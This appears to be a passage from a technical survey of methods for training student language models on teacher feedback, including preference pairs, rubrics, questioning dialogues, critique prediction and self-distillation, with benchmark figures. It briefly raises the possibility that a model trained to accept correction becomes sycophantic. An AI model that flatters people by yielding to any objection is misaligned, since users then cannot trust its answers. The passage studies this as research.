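Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, removed the judge altogether. Before training, the student answers every prompt once. After a short warm-up on the teacher's answers, the student trains on pairs, with the teacher's answer T marked as the better one and the student's original answer S as the worse. If p₀ stands for the student's probabilities just after the warm-up, the loss for a pair is

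Loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln( p(T) / p₀(T) ) − ln( p(S) / p₀(S) ) ] )

This is Direct Preference Optimization, a common method of training on preferences. It raises the probability of T relative to S from its level after the warm-up, and β controls how far the student may move from the warmed-up model. Chen's group calls the method semi on-policy because the rejected answers come from the student but stay fixed during training.

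SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD.

Training worked best when the rejected answers came from the student itself. On LMSYS, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.2 with its own earlier answers, 48.0 with answers from a Llama model, and 47.7 with deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini. This is some of the clearest evidence that a black-box method benefits from information about the particular student.

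However, when Chen's group replaced the rejected answers with new ones from the student partway through training, the score fell to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on the timing. The student had improved by then, but the method still labelled whatever it wrote as the worse answer. Zhao and colleagues' success with a fixed set of student answers also favours reusing old ones, though their teacher could give high scores to good tokens in them, while SODA can only make the whole rejected answer less likely.

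That assumption is a serious problem when an older model teaches a more capable successor. Chen's group restricts the method to small students and expects it to work less well as the student approaches the teacher's ability. If the new model advised the employee to tell her manager, and explained why better than the old model did, SODA would train it away from that answer.

### Written criteria in place of a learned judge

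In Rubric-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD), Hong's group had the teacher read four of its own answers to a prompt and eight of the student's, then write 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. In a separate step, the teacher checked each student answer against the criteria without being told which model wrote it. The reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met, and GRPO trained the student on these rewards.

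In one of their examples, a student had to show that an equation has no solution. One answer was sound but incomplete, and another invented a derivation and guessed 337. Their single overall marks, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.70 and 0.55. With the rubric, they earned 17 and 5 out of 22 points, or 0.77 and 0.23. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so the wider gap is less of an advantage than it looks. The rubric helps only if it ranks or spaces the answers better.

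With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, ROPD raised the student's AIME'24 score from 24.2% to 65.0%. Training with a single overall mark from the same teacher scored only 2.5 points lower, so most of the gain came from having a strong model grade the answers at all. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the gain was 1.6 points.

What the teacher read before writing the criteria made a difference:

| What the teacher read | AIME'24 |
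|---|---|
| The problem only | 60.8% |
| The problem and its own answers | 61.4% |
| The problem and the student's answers | 62.3% |
| The problem, four of its own answers and the student's | 65.0% |
| The problem, one of its own answers and the student's | 47.1% |

The last row is another case of rewarding resemblance. The teacher had seen only one answer, so it probably wrote criteria that fitted one route to the solution and penalized other valid routes. The student did far worse than when the teacher had seen no answers.

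Hong's group also compared ROPD with ordinary on-policy distillation, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher for both. Averaged over four mathematics competitions, ROPD scored 45.9% and ordinary on-policy distillation 32.8%, even though ROPD used only the teacher's text. Using rubric scores, the group ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 35% when it ranked answers by the probability the teacher gave them.

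The second figure is a little unfair to on-policy distillation, which uses the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities rather than the teacher's alone. The rubrics also include a heavily weighted check on the final answer, so the teacher partly served as an answer key. This works when the teacher can solve the problem or recognise a correct solution, but it is harder to arrange for the employee's report.

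### What a mark out of ten leaves out

Rubrics reveal the most about the teacher's standards. A developer can read them and remove a bad criterion before it affects the student. Lion's referee gives only scores, under headings the developer chose, and GAD's judge gives a number that could reflect honesty, length or a particular closing line. But the rubric is still converted to a number before the student learns from it, and much of the information is lost.

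Suppose the teacher writes four criteria for the employee's report:

| Criterion | Weight | Evasive draft | Blunt draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the manager that the client received wrong figures | 5 | No | Yes |
| Gives the correct figures | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a suitable tone | 3 | Yes | No |
| Is short enough to send | 2 | Yes | No |

Both drafts earn 9 of the 14 points, or about 6.4 out of ten, though one misleads the manager and the other is honest but rude and too long. The teacher may well think nothing else can make up for concealment, but a weighted sum can't reflect that unless disclosure has more weight than all the other criteria combined.

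GRPO then uses only how each draft's score compares with the group's average. If all eight of the student's drafts hide the error, the most polished one still scores above that average, so training makes the student more likely to write drafts like it, even if its score is low.

The mark also comes without a reason, so the student can't tell which sentence was at fault, or that the manager would go on relying on figures he believes the client has. In ROPD the teacher has already written part of the explanation in the criteria, but the student never reads them.

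## Questions and corrections within a conversation

In a conversation, the teacher can explain its assessment of the student's work instead of only giving a mark out of ten. It can point to the sentence that went wrong, and the student can ask about what it doesn't understand. In nearly all of the experiments below, the student's weights stay fixed, so it retains nothing it learns after the conversation ends.

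### Asking about an unseen document

*INTERACT* tests whether a student can learn about a document by asking questions. The researchers collected 1,347 items: song lyrics, news articles, film plots, academic papers and images. The texts all date from 2024, after the tested models' training data ends. GPT-4o wrote a nine-question quiz on each item, with questions ranging from middle-school to graduate level.

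The teacher has the document, and the student sees only the teacher's replies. The student asks one question per turn for five turns and takes the quiz after each. For comparison, the researchers also gave students a written lesson, a summary of the document by GPT-4o, either alone or followed by five turns of questions. These are the average quiz scores on the four kinds of text, in per cent:

| Student | No information | Five questions | Lesson | Lesson, then five questions | Teacher with the document |
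|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 8B | 38.1 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| Llama 70B | 60.3 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 91.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8 | 59.7 | 67.7 | 69.4 | 82.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 46.8 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 76.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 9B | 47.2 | 63.7 | 75.4 | 77.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8 | 65.2 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 89.8 |

Every student learned a lot by asking questions, but none scored as high as it did by reading the lesson. The gap ranged from 3.5 points for Mistral Nemo to 12.6 for Gemma 27B. According to the abstract of *INTERACT*, published at a computational linguistics conference in 2025, students matched the lesson "in as few as five dialogue turns". That may be true for particular models and kinds of material, but it isn't true of any model's average here. For a student that had already read the lesson, five questions added only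 1.6 to 2.8 points.

The starting scores are oddly high for a quiz on unseen documents. The researchers rewrote questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer without the document, but they stopped after five tries per question, and GPT-4o-mini still answered 47.9% of the questions correctly without the document. Some questions, such as one about the effect of repeating a song's chorus, are easy to guess.

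The comparison also favours the lesson, because GPT-4o wrote it while a weaker model answered the student's questions. When Llama 8B wrote the lessons for a Llama 8B student, the student averaged 65.4% with the lesson alone, compared with 70.9% when GPT-4o wrote them, so GPT-4o's better lessons accounted for about half of that student's 11-point shortfall. Asking five questions after the lesson brought the student to about 72% in both cases, a gain of about 6 points with Llama 8B's lessons and less than 1 with GPT-4o's. This suggests that questions are most useful when the teacher has left something out.

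Using a stronger teacher in the dialogue made little difference to the students' scores. Replacing a Llama 8B teacher with a 70B one changed the 8B student's scores by between −0.5 and +1.5 points, depending on the kind of text. Giving the 70B student the 8B teacher changed its scores by between −1.4 and +0.7. This is weaker evidence than it seems that an older model can teach its successor, because the students had already read a lesson, which left the dialogue little to add with either teacher. The teacher also had the document, so it mostly had to look things up, which a small model can do fairly well.

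### Reading another student's conversation

The INTERACT researchers also tested whether a student has to ask the questions itself. They gave the 8B student the 70B student's conversations to read, and the other way round, then set the same quizzes. The students in this table had no lesson:

| | 8B, own conversation | 8B, reading 70B's | 70B, own conversation | 70B, reading 8B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
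| Academic papers | 67.9 | 65.1 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Film plots | 41.4 | 44.3 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| News articles | 76.3 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| Song lyrics | 56.9 | 59.8 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

The weaker student gained little from the stronger student's conversations. The researchers conclude that learning depends on the student's own ability to ask questions, and that seeing another student's conversations can't replace taking part in one.

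The same results also support a nearly opposite conclusion, that a student does not need to ask the questions itself. The 8B student averaged 61.5% after reading conversations in which it had asked no questions, compared with 60.6% after its own conversations and 38.1% with no information. Passive reading therefore gave it the full benefit of the dialogue. The 70B student averaged 1.4 points lower after reading the weaker student's conversations than after its own. When the students also had a lesson, their scores after their own conversations and after borrowed ones always differed by less than 2 points.

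The researchers' conclusion holds in a narrower form, that better questions did little for a weaker student. But the broader claim about engagement depends on comparing students that asked their own questions with students that read another student's conversation, and the two did about equally well. This may be partly because two Llama models would probably ask similar questions about a film plot, and neither has a misunderstanding that the teacher needs to find. A student that confuses tact with concealment might learn little from reading the teacher's conversation with a student that doesn't. Where borrowed conversations do work, a developer can record them once and reuse them like any other fixed dataset.

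How much a student gets from a recorded conversation also depends on the student's ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave several models the same finished games of 20 Questions, in which a player works out a hidden object from yes-or-no answers. The stronger models identified the object more reliably.

### Newer models still ask too little

The students in INTERACT are models from 2024. More recent experiments on different tasks show a similar gap between receiving information and having to ask for it.

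*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four current models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Each task leaves out a few facts that only a human operator would know, for example that one van must be back by 10:00. A simulated operator, tuned on 79 sessions with real people, answers questions but doesn't volunteer a list of the missing facts. The score is a loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out.

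When GPT-6.1 Sol had all the facts in advance, its plans had an average loss of 0.03. When it had to ask for them, its initial plans had a loss of 0.60, and 58% were unworkable. The other three models did worse, with 79% to 98% of their initial plans unworkable. Revising the plan after the operator rejected it reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's loss to 0.42.

The models also had trouble telling which facts they needed. Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the important facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the others. What the employee should do depends on whether the client has already acted on the wrong figures, but probably not on which spreadsheet they came from.

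This is a harsher test than INTERACT because the operator refuses general questions such as "is there anything else I should know?", which a teacher trying to help could answer. But Huang and colleagues found a related weakness when the student could choose from a list of missing facts. Their models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly always recognised that a logic problem lacked information, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking too soon, even though they could solve the problems once they had the facts. A teacher that only answers questions may therefore never supply a fact the student needs.

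### Training a student to ask better questions

Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Students*, tried to train student models to ask better questions. The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B. They chose mathematics and coding problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually couldn't. The student asks a question in each of five turns, and the teacher replies under instructions not to give away the answer. After each reply, the student attempts the problem five times, and the score is the chance that at least one attempt is right.

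Conversation alone raised Qwen's score from 10% to 96% in mathematics and Mistral's from 10% to 75% in coding, before either model was trained to ask questions.

The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers asked the student for only its final answer, so at the start it had to solve a multi-step problem without writing out its working, which the conversation then supplied. When the researchers used a second copy of Qwen-7B as the teacher, the student did about as well as with the 72B model. They suggest that writing out the reasoning in conversation mattered more than the teacher's knowledge.

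In coding, the teacher's strength did matter. The 32B and 72B teachers raised Qwen-7B's score by about 30 and 40 points, while the 7B and 14B teachers lowered it. The 14B teacher could solve every problem it taught but failed to pass on that knowledge. INTERACT's result on teacher strength may not generalize, since explaining code is harder than looking up a fact in an article.

To train the student, Ambati and colleagues sampled several questions at each turn, put each to the teacher, and tested the student after each reply. They then fine-tuned the student on the question that led to the highest score and used Direct Preference Optimization to favour that question over the others. These weight updates teach the student how to ask questions, but the teacher's answers to any particular problem remain only in the conversation.

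In mathematics, the training mostly helped Qwen reach high accuracy with fewer questions. After one question, Qwen scored 51% without training, 71% when trained on its own candidate questions, and 78% when trained on candidates from a 30B model. After five questions, all three versions scored 96% or 97%. In coding, Qwen's average improvement was only 0.6 or 1.4 points, which could easily be chance, while Mistral's was 5.2 or 7.2 points.

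Showing the teacher an attempt also helped. In coding, when the teacher commented on Qwen's draft after two questions, Qwen scored 68% at that point instead of 57%, and the advantage lasted to the end of the conversation. In mathematics, comments worked better when they came before the first question.

### Correction or just another try

To separate the benefit of correction from that of simply trying again, Cupiał and colleagues compared three conditions: with no comments, with comments the student wrote on its own work, and with comments from whichever of the thirteen teachers suited that student best. A program checked the answers, and in these tests the teachers didn't have the solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the tenth attempt:

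| Task | No comments | Own comments | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Language puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Students who retried without comments improved 43% to 56% as much as they did with their best teachers. Those teachers added about another 10 to 17 points. A developer should probably expect less, since the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results.

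Most of the benefit came early. The second attempt, which was the first with feedback, accounted for 31% to 58% of the total gain, and the first five attempts accounted for 71% to 87%.

Across the four tasks, the student's identity explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, while the teacher's explained only 1% to 12%. These shares depend on the models in the study, which ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. No teacher can help a tiny model much with olympiad mathematics, and the teacher would probably explain more of the variation among students of similar ability.

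When the researchers compared two teachers of the same student, the teacher that solved fewer problems itself got better results in 29% to 41% of cases. An older model could therefore be a useful critic of a stronger one, at least on problems with checkable answers.

Giving the teacher the correct answer helped when it could not have solved the problem itself. In tests where four Gemma models served as both teachers and students, this raised the share of language puzzles solved from 19.5% to 46.3%, but the share of grid puzzles only from 36.2% to 40.8%. In mathematics, showing the teacher a full solution helped no more than showing it the final answer.

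A student model may fail to correct its errors even when its teacher has the right answers. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers and, for some tests, full solutions, then had it comment on the work of five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated how well a student would do if it used all the feedback it received. After ten rounds, even the best students were 15–25% below that level on competition mathematics and 3–8% below it on graduate-level science questions. Most of the remaining errors came from students failing to use clear and accurate feedback, not from bad feedback.

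Detailed comments still worked much better than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. With detailed comments, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the 30 mathematics problems, which was 26.7 percentage points, or eight problems, more than with the simpler feedback.

### Testing the student with the teacher's words hidden

A student can pass a test by copying the teacher's comments if they are still visible. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) designed a test that rules this out. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning and kept the student, Llama-3.1-8B, frozen.

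The teacher first discusses a mathematics problem with the student for up to 22 turns. The student then attempts a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It can see its own side of the conversation, but a placeholder replaces everything the teacher wrote. The researchers sample 16 answers to the new problem without the conversation and 16 with it. When the student improves, the gain is

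Gain = (share correct after − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

If the student goes from 40% to 55%, for example, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. The teacher's reward is based on this gain, with a deduction for using too many words. If another model judges that the teacher made a factual error or gave away the solution, the teacher gets a fixed penalty instead.

In the employee's case, this test would hide the teacher's objections and give the student a new problem, such as a missed deadline that someone wants to keep from a client. If the teacher had dictated an honest report, the student would have nothing useful to apply. But if the teacher had led the student to write that the manager would keep relying on figures he believes are correct, the student could apply that reasoning to the client. Macina's group tested only mathematics, where it is much easier to write a second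 problem that calls for the same method.

Training raised the gain from 0.22 to 0.29 for a 27B-parameter teacher and from 0.10 to 0.25 for a 4B one. The 0.10 figure is unreliable because most of the 4B teacher's turns were empty when they reached the student. Students of the trained 27B teacher had a gain of 0.46 on the problem they had discussed, so a good part of the benefit did not carry over even to a close variant.

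The test was poor at distinguishing good teaching from bad. Competent teachers all had gains between 0.19 and 0.29, and two models that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still had gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues infer that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, which remain visible. Cupiał's group found the same problem with retries. The main comparisons don't include the natural baseline, a student that worked through the first problem alone.

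Hiding the teacher's words also wasn't enough to stop it from giving away answers. A 4B teacher trained without the penalties gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with them. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the penalties and 0.25 with them. Giving away the answer no longer raised the teacher's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. Each version of the 4B teacher comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

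The full method changed how the 27B teacher taught. Requests for the student to justify its reasoning rose from 9% to 22% of the teacher's moves, although the reward did not explicitly encourage them. Explanations fell from 19% to 4%, which the researchers attributed to the penalties. The teacher also stopped asking the student to work independently. Each conversation covered only one problem, so there was no later problem on which withdrawing help could prove useful.

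## Training on conversations so that the lesson lasts

To make the lessons of a conversation last, a developer can reward the student for answering correctly after the teacher comments, train it to predict the comments, or train it to give the corrected answer straight away.

These three training methods would probably produce different models in the employee's case. A student rewarded only for recovering might still wait for someone to object to the cover-up. One trained to predict the comments might raise the objection itself, and one trained on the corrected answer might advise honesty from the start.

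### Rewarding the student for using a correction

Klissarov and colleagues reward the student for reaching the right answer with the help of a teacher's hints. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on mathematics alone, then tested it on other subjects, again with a teacher commenting on failures. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
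|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.9 |

Both trained versions used reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the difference between them came from the conversations. Language puzzles account for two thirds of the average gain. The version trained on conversations also improved on tasks without a teacher, beating both other versions on seven of ten, including maze navigation, Wordle and poker, though its score on code editing fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

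Part of the benefit may simply be a greater willingness to try something else. In the conversations that Klissarov's group published, the untrained model repeated the same wrong answer after a precise correction, while the trained one revised its approach. A problem counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, so a model that had only learned to vary its answers would also score higher. (The group also asks whether a model trained to accept correction might become sycophantic.)

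The teacher and student can be the same model, because the teacher is given the solution and the student is not. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, an overlapping DeepMind team, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), tested how much the teacher's ability matters, using Gemma 3 12B as the student. The untrained student solved more problems when tested with stronger teachers. But using a stronger teacher only during training made much less difference when every student was then tested with the same teacher. An older model could therefore train a more capable successor to take correction, at least on problems where the older model can be given the answers.

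### Live conversations and recorded ones

Cook and colleagues also compared live reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on recorded conversations, using competition mathematics for both. To make the recordings, they had the untrained student talk with the teacher and kept the conversations that ended in a correct answer. The student then trained on its own turns in those conversations.

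One test split mathematics problems into pieces and revealed them over several turns, as a user might when adding details they forgot to mention. The untrained model solved 62.7% of the problems. Reinforcement learning on single answers raised this only to 63.7%, while training on recorded conversations raised it to 67.1% and training on live ones to 69.9%. All versions scored between 92.0% and 94.4% when they saw the whole problem at once.

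Recorded conversations produced about 60% as much gain as live ones, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly. Live training had a larger advantage on ordinary competition problems with a teacher's comments.

The advantage may have causes other than live interaction. The researchers made the recordings in a single round, so the student never trained on conversations from its improved versions. They also discarded failed conversations, whereas reinforcement learning makes the behaviour in them less likely. The live method multiplied the reward by 0.7 for each extra turn, so success on the fourth turn earned about a third of the reward for success on the first. A developer could add several of these features to recorded training, for example by making new recordings after each round.

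The extra text in a conversation doesn't explain the result. Cook's group gave the single-answer method four times as many attempts per problem, so that both methods generated the same amount of text. That version did about as well on the first turn but fell further behind as the conversation continued.

Training on conversations did little by itself to make the student ask questions. Cook's group therefore added a preliminary stage, in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions and fine-tuned the student on the edited conversations. To make the questions useful, they let the student see the solution while writing them. They replaced a wrong answer at turn t with probability 0.75ᵗ, which is 75% on the first turn and 32% on the fourth. After this stage and reinforcement learning, the student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification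 when given a problem in pieces. This may help with the tendency to stop asking too soon, although the researchers again tested only mathematics and code.

### Whether the first answer improves

Klissarov's group acknowledges that its method still lacks a critical piece, a way to consolidate what a model learns in conversation into permanent knowledge.

One way to look for consolidation is to test the student's first answer, before anyone has commented on it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations with two attempts and a critique in between. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, wrote the critiques. The table shows how well the students did on their first attempt, as a percentage for the first four tests and a mark out of ten for stories:

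| Test | Untrained | Rewarding single answers | Rewarding conversations | Training on revised answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Mathematics | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

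Rewarding conversations worked no better than rewarding single answers, except on the matrix puzzles, where it worked far better. On the other tests, the student apparently learned to use critiques but not to avoid the errors that prompted them. Training the student on revised answers or to predict critiques improved its first answers on every test, but much less in mathematics than on the puzzles.

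Song and colleagues didn't compare these students with a student trained directly on the large model's own solutions, so the results don't show that criticism works better than static distillation from the same teacher. They do show that a developer can store the benefit of criticism in the weights.

### Learning to predict the teacher's comments

To train a student to predict comments, the developer shows it a problem x and its own attempt y, and fine-tunes it on the teacher's comment c:

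Comment loss = −Σₙ ln p(cₙ | c₍<ₙ₎, x, y)

Song's group scaled this loss by a coefficient and added it to the usual reward for correct answers. Training treats the attempt as fixed, so the loss trains only the student's criticism of it, although the same model weights also produce the student's answers.

Song's group suggests that practice at criticism can improve first answers because critiques give a struggling student something to learn from when rewards are rare. On the matrix puzzles, the untrained student succeeded about once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, there is a 99% chance that all eight answers in a group fail, and the student then learns nothing from GRPO's correctness reward because every answer has the same score. Every failure still comes with a critique, which can identify the error. Song's group also showed, in a simplified mathematical model, that predicting critiques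 can change parts of the network that the occasional reward barely affects.

For the employee's report, the student would learn to predict the comment that follows its own evasive draft, such as "the manager will go on relying on figures he believes are correct". To do this, it would have to work out from the draft who is being misled. It is unclear whether it would then stop writing such drafts, because these experiments tested for that kind of change only on puzzles, mathematics and stories.

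Klissarov's group used comment prediction to teach self-correction. During training, the teacher could see the solution, but the student had to predict the teacher's comments without seeing it. At test time, the student criticised its own attempt and then revised it. This training improved self-correction markedly. The student did better with its own comments than a student did with comments from a teacher that had the solution, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that practice with an informed teacher keeps the student from repeating itself without making progress when it criticises its own work.

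Song's group found a similar benefit when students criticised and revised their own answers for up to five rounds. Rewarding students for critiques that led to better revisions wasn't enough in mathematics, but adding the comment loss helped considerably. The improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

A successor trained this way could keep applying an older model's standards after the developer has retired that model. It would also learn the older model's mistaken objections, because the loss rewards predicting a comment accurately whether or not the comment is right.

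### Putting the correction into the first answer

The most direct method trains the model that hasn't seen the feedback to behave like the model that has. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do this with a single model. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x and receives feedback f, such as a failed test from a coding website. The same model then reads the feedback and rescores the answer it has already written. The loss is

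Loss = Σₙ Σⱼ p(j | y₍<ₙ₎, x) · ln( p(j | y₍<ₙ₎, x) / p(j | y₍<ₙ₎, x, f) )

This is the reverse KL of on-policy distillation, with the model that has read the feedback as the teacher. (For stability, the researchers used a symmetric variant of KL in practice, along with a teacher whose weights changed more slowly than the student's.)

Student B begins its reply to the employee with "Sure" a third of the time. Suppose it then reads a comment that its draft hides the error. If the comment lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.02, the token's score is ln(0.02/0.333), or about −2.8, and training makes that opening less likely even when no comment is present. If the comment leaves the probability at one third, the score is zero and the student learns nothing from this token. The method can therefore store only corrections that the student can use within the conversation.

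This probably explains why model size mattered. Self-distillation clearly beat GRPO with Qwen3-8B, beat it only slightly with smaller Qwen3 models, and did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A capable successor should benefit more than these small models did, even if an older, weaker model writes the comments.

With Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the scores were:

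| Training | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers written with feedback | 42.7% |
| Self-distillation from feedback | 48.8% |

The third row shows a static version of the same idea. The starting model used the feedback to write new answers, and the student trained on the successful ones. This method needed twice as many generated answers and still scored 6 points lower than self-distillation.

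The live method's teacher also improved during training, but that can't explain much of the gap, because a teacher frozen at the start did nearly as well. The remaining differences are that the live method's student wrote its own training text and learned from probabilities instead of text alone, and that the static version used only successes.

Training and testing appear to have used the same 131 problems, with extra test cases held back for the final score. The table is therefore better evidence that the student retained corrections to these problems than that it could solve new ones. On separate test questions in science and tool use, where the only feedback was the student's own successful attempts, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

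A model can learn from privileged information in this way without any dialogue. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used worked solutions to mathematics problems in place of feedback in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. Their method performed about as well as GRPO on competition mathematics while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. The reduction came mostly from limiting practice answers to 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,384 for GRPO, which needs finished answers. A teacher's comment is therefore one of several kinds of information that a developer can distil into the weights, and a worked solution may work just as well.

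Song's group uses the revised answer itself. After reading the critique, the student writes a second answer y₁, and the developer trains it to write that answer in response to the original prompt:

Loss = −( R − b ) · ln p(y₁ | x)

R is the revised answer's reward and b is the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25. GRPO would instead compare each revision with the average revision. If the critiques worked so well that every revision was right, all the weights would then be zero, and the student would learn nothing from the most effective critiques.

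When the group replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was right, students trained on the revised answers did worse. This is good evidence that the content of the critiques helped, not just the chance to try again.

### What the feedback should contain

Comparing a student's answer with a complete solution can penalise steps that were already right, even though the solution contains everything the student needs. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared giving a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student a reference solution with giving it a step-by-step critique by QwQ-32B. Using both the reference solution and the student's work, QwQ-32B copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote the first wrong one.

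Students trained with the critique averaged 35.8% on test problems, compared with 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The scores are uncertain because the test had only 30 problems, and because Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best checkpoint on those same problems.

The token scores in their examples suggest a reason for the difference. When given the reference solution, the teacher assigned lower probabilities to most of the student's tokens, even in a fully correct answer, because the reference used different wording and a different approach. When given the critique, it mainly penalized tokens just after the error. Telling the teacher "this step is correct" without repeating the step made its scores for correct steps negative again.

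The employee's draft might contain a clear list of corrected figures and one sentence that hides what happened. Training on a complete model answer would discourage the list too if that answer arranged the figures differently. A critique that kept the list and replaced the misleading sentence would target the dishonesty more precisely. If the whole draft were evasive, though, the critique would have to replace all of it and would lose this advantage, as happened when Kara and Ersoy's student made no useful progress on a problem.

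Hübotter and colleagues found that when the teacher already had the program's output and a successful solution as feedback, also showing it the student's entire failed attempt lowered the student's score from 48.3% to 44.5%. The teacher became too inclined to repeat what the student had written. The two findings are compatible if a teacher that copies the student's steps encourages the student to keep the good ones but is less likely to correct the bad ones.

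Even useful feedback doesn't always produce much learning. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to complete customer-service tasks and to write code that operates several apps. The feedback came from tools and programs instead of a teacher. Self-distillation from that feedback scored 2.3 percentage points lower than GRPO on customer service and 7.1 points lower on the apps. Hübotter found the opposite on programming problems.

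Adding a loss for predicting the feedback raised the scores by 6.4 and 10.7 points, enough to beat GRPO on both tests. Guo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training help each other, because a model that can predict the result of an action is better able to learn from it. The same may be true of a teacher's comments, which Song's group tested both methods on, but Guo's experiments didn't involve a teacher.

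Self-distillation can also stall when the student improves but the teacher's ability to interpret feedback does not. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by also training the teacher on the results of the student's attempts. The method beat earlier self-distillation methods on science and code, but tests on mathematics and on students with little initial skill showed its limits compared with reinforcement learning from outcomes.

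### Experiments modelled on how children learn

A smaller line of research borrows from the way adults respond to children's speech. Trial-and-Demonstration, a 2024 framework for teaching words to language models, lets a student model try to use language and then shows it a teacher's version. The student benefited from the teacher's choice of words.

*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to conversation in a system called ContingentChat. The student, a 125-million-parameter model trained on 100 million words, often repeated itself or failed to answer what someone had just said. The student continued excerpts from telephone conversations, and Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its replies. The researchers then trained the student to prefer the rewritten replies to its own, over five rounds with different conversations.

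The student's replies became more grammatical and more coherent. Adapting the teacher's vocabulary to the student's level added little. Students trained on fewer words had trouble sustaining a conversation, so this kind of teaching seems to require a basic command of language. Salhan and colleagues measured the quality of conversation, which is little evidence of whether a student would pick up a teacher's judgement.

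### Turning conversations into pre-training text

A developer can also have two existing models hold conversations and add the transcripts to the text a new model first trains on. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes this method for a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters. Two copies of GPT-OSS-120B played teacher and student on 3.6 million mathematics problems. The teacher had the reference answer, usually just the final result, and asked questions until the student got it right. The K2 team kept the conversations that the teacher ended within 100 turns, which gave 8.1 million dialogues totaling about 38 billion tokens.

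The new model only reads these conversations, much like the students in *INTERACT* that read someone else's conversations, so it never sees a teacher respond to its own mistakes. But because the transcripts keep the student's reasoning and the teacher's messages, ordinary pre-training would teach the model both to revise an answer and to predict the teacher's questions.

A typical dialogue is one solution followed by the teacher's approval, even though the team had chosen problems that needed long solutions. In samples of each type, the teacher accepted the first attempt 50–80% of the time, and the median dialogue has one student turn. The 38 billion tokens of dialogue are less than 0.2% of the 22 trillion on which most of the models trained, so the models' overall scores can't be used to measure what the dialogues contributed.

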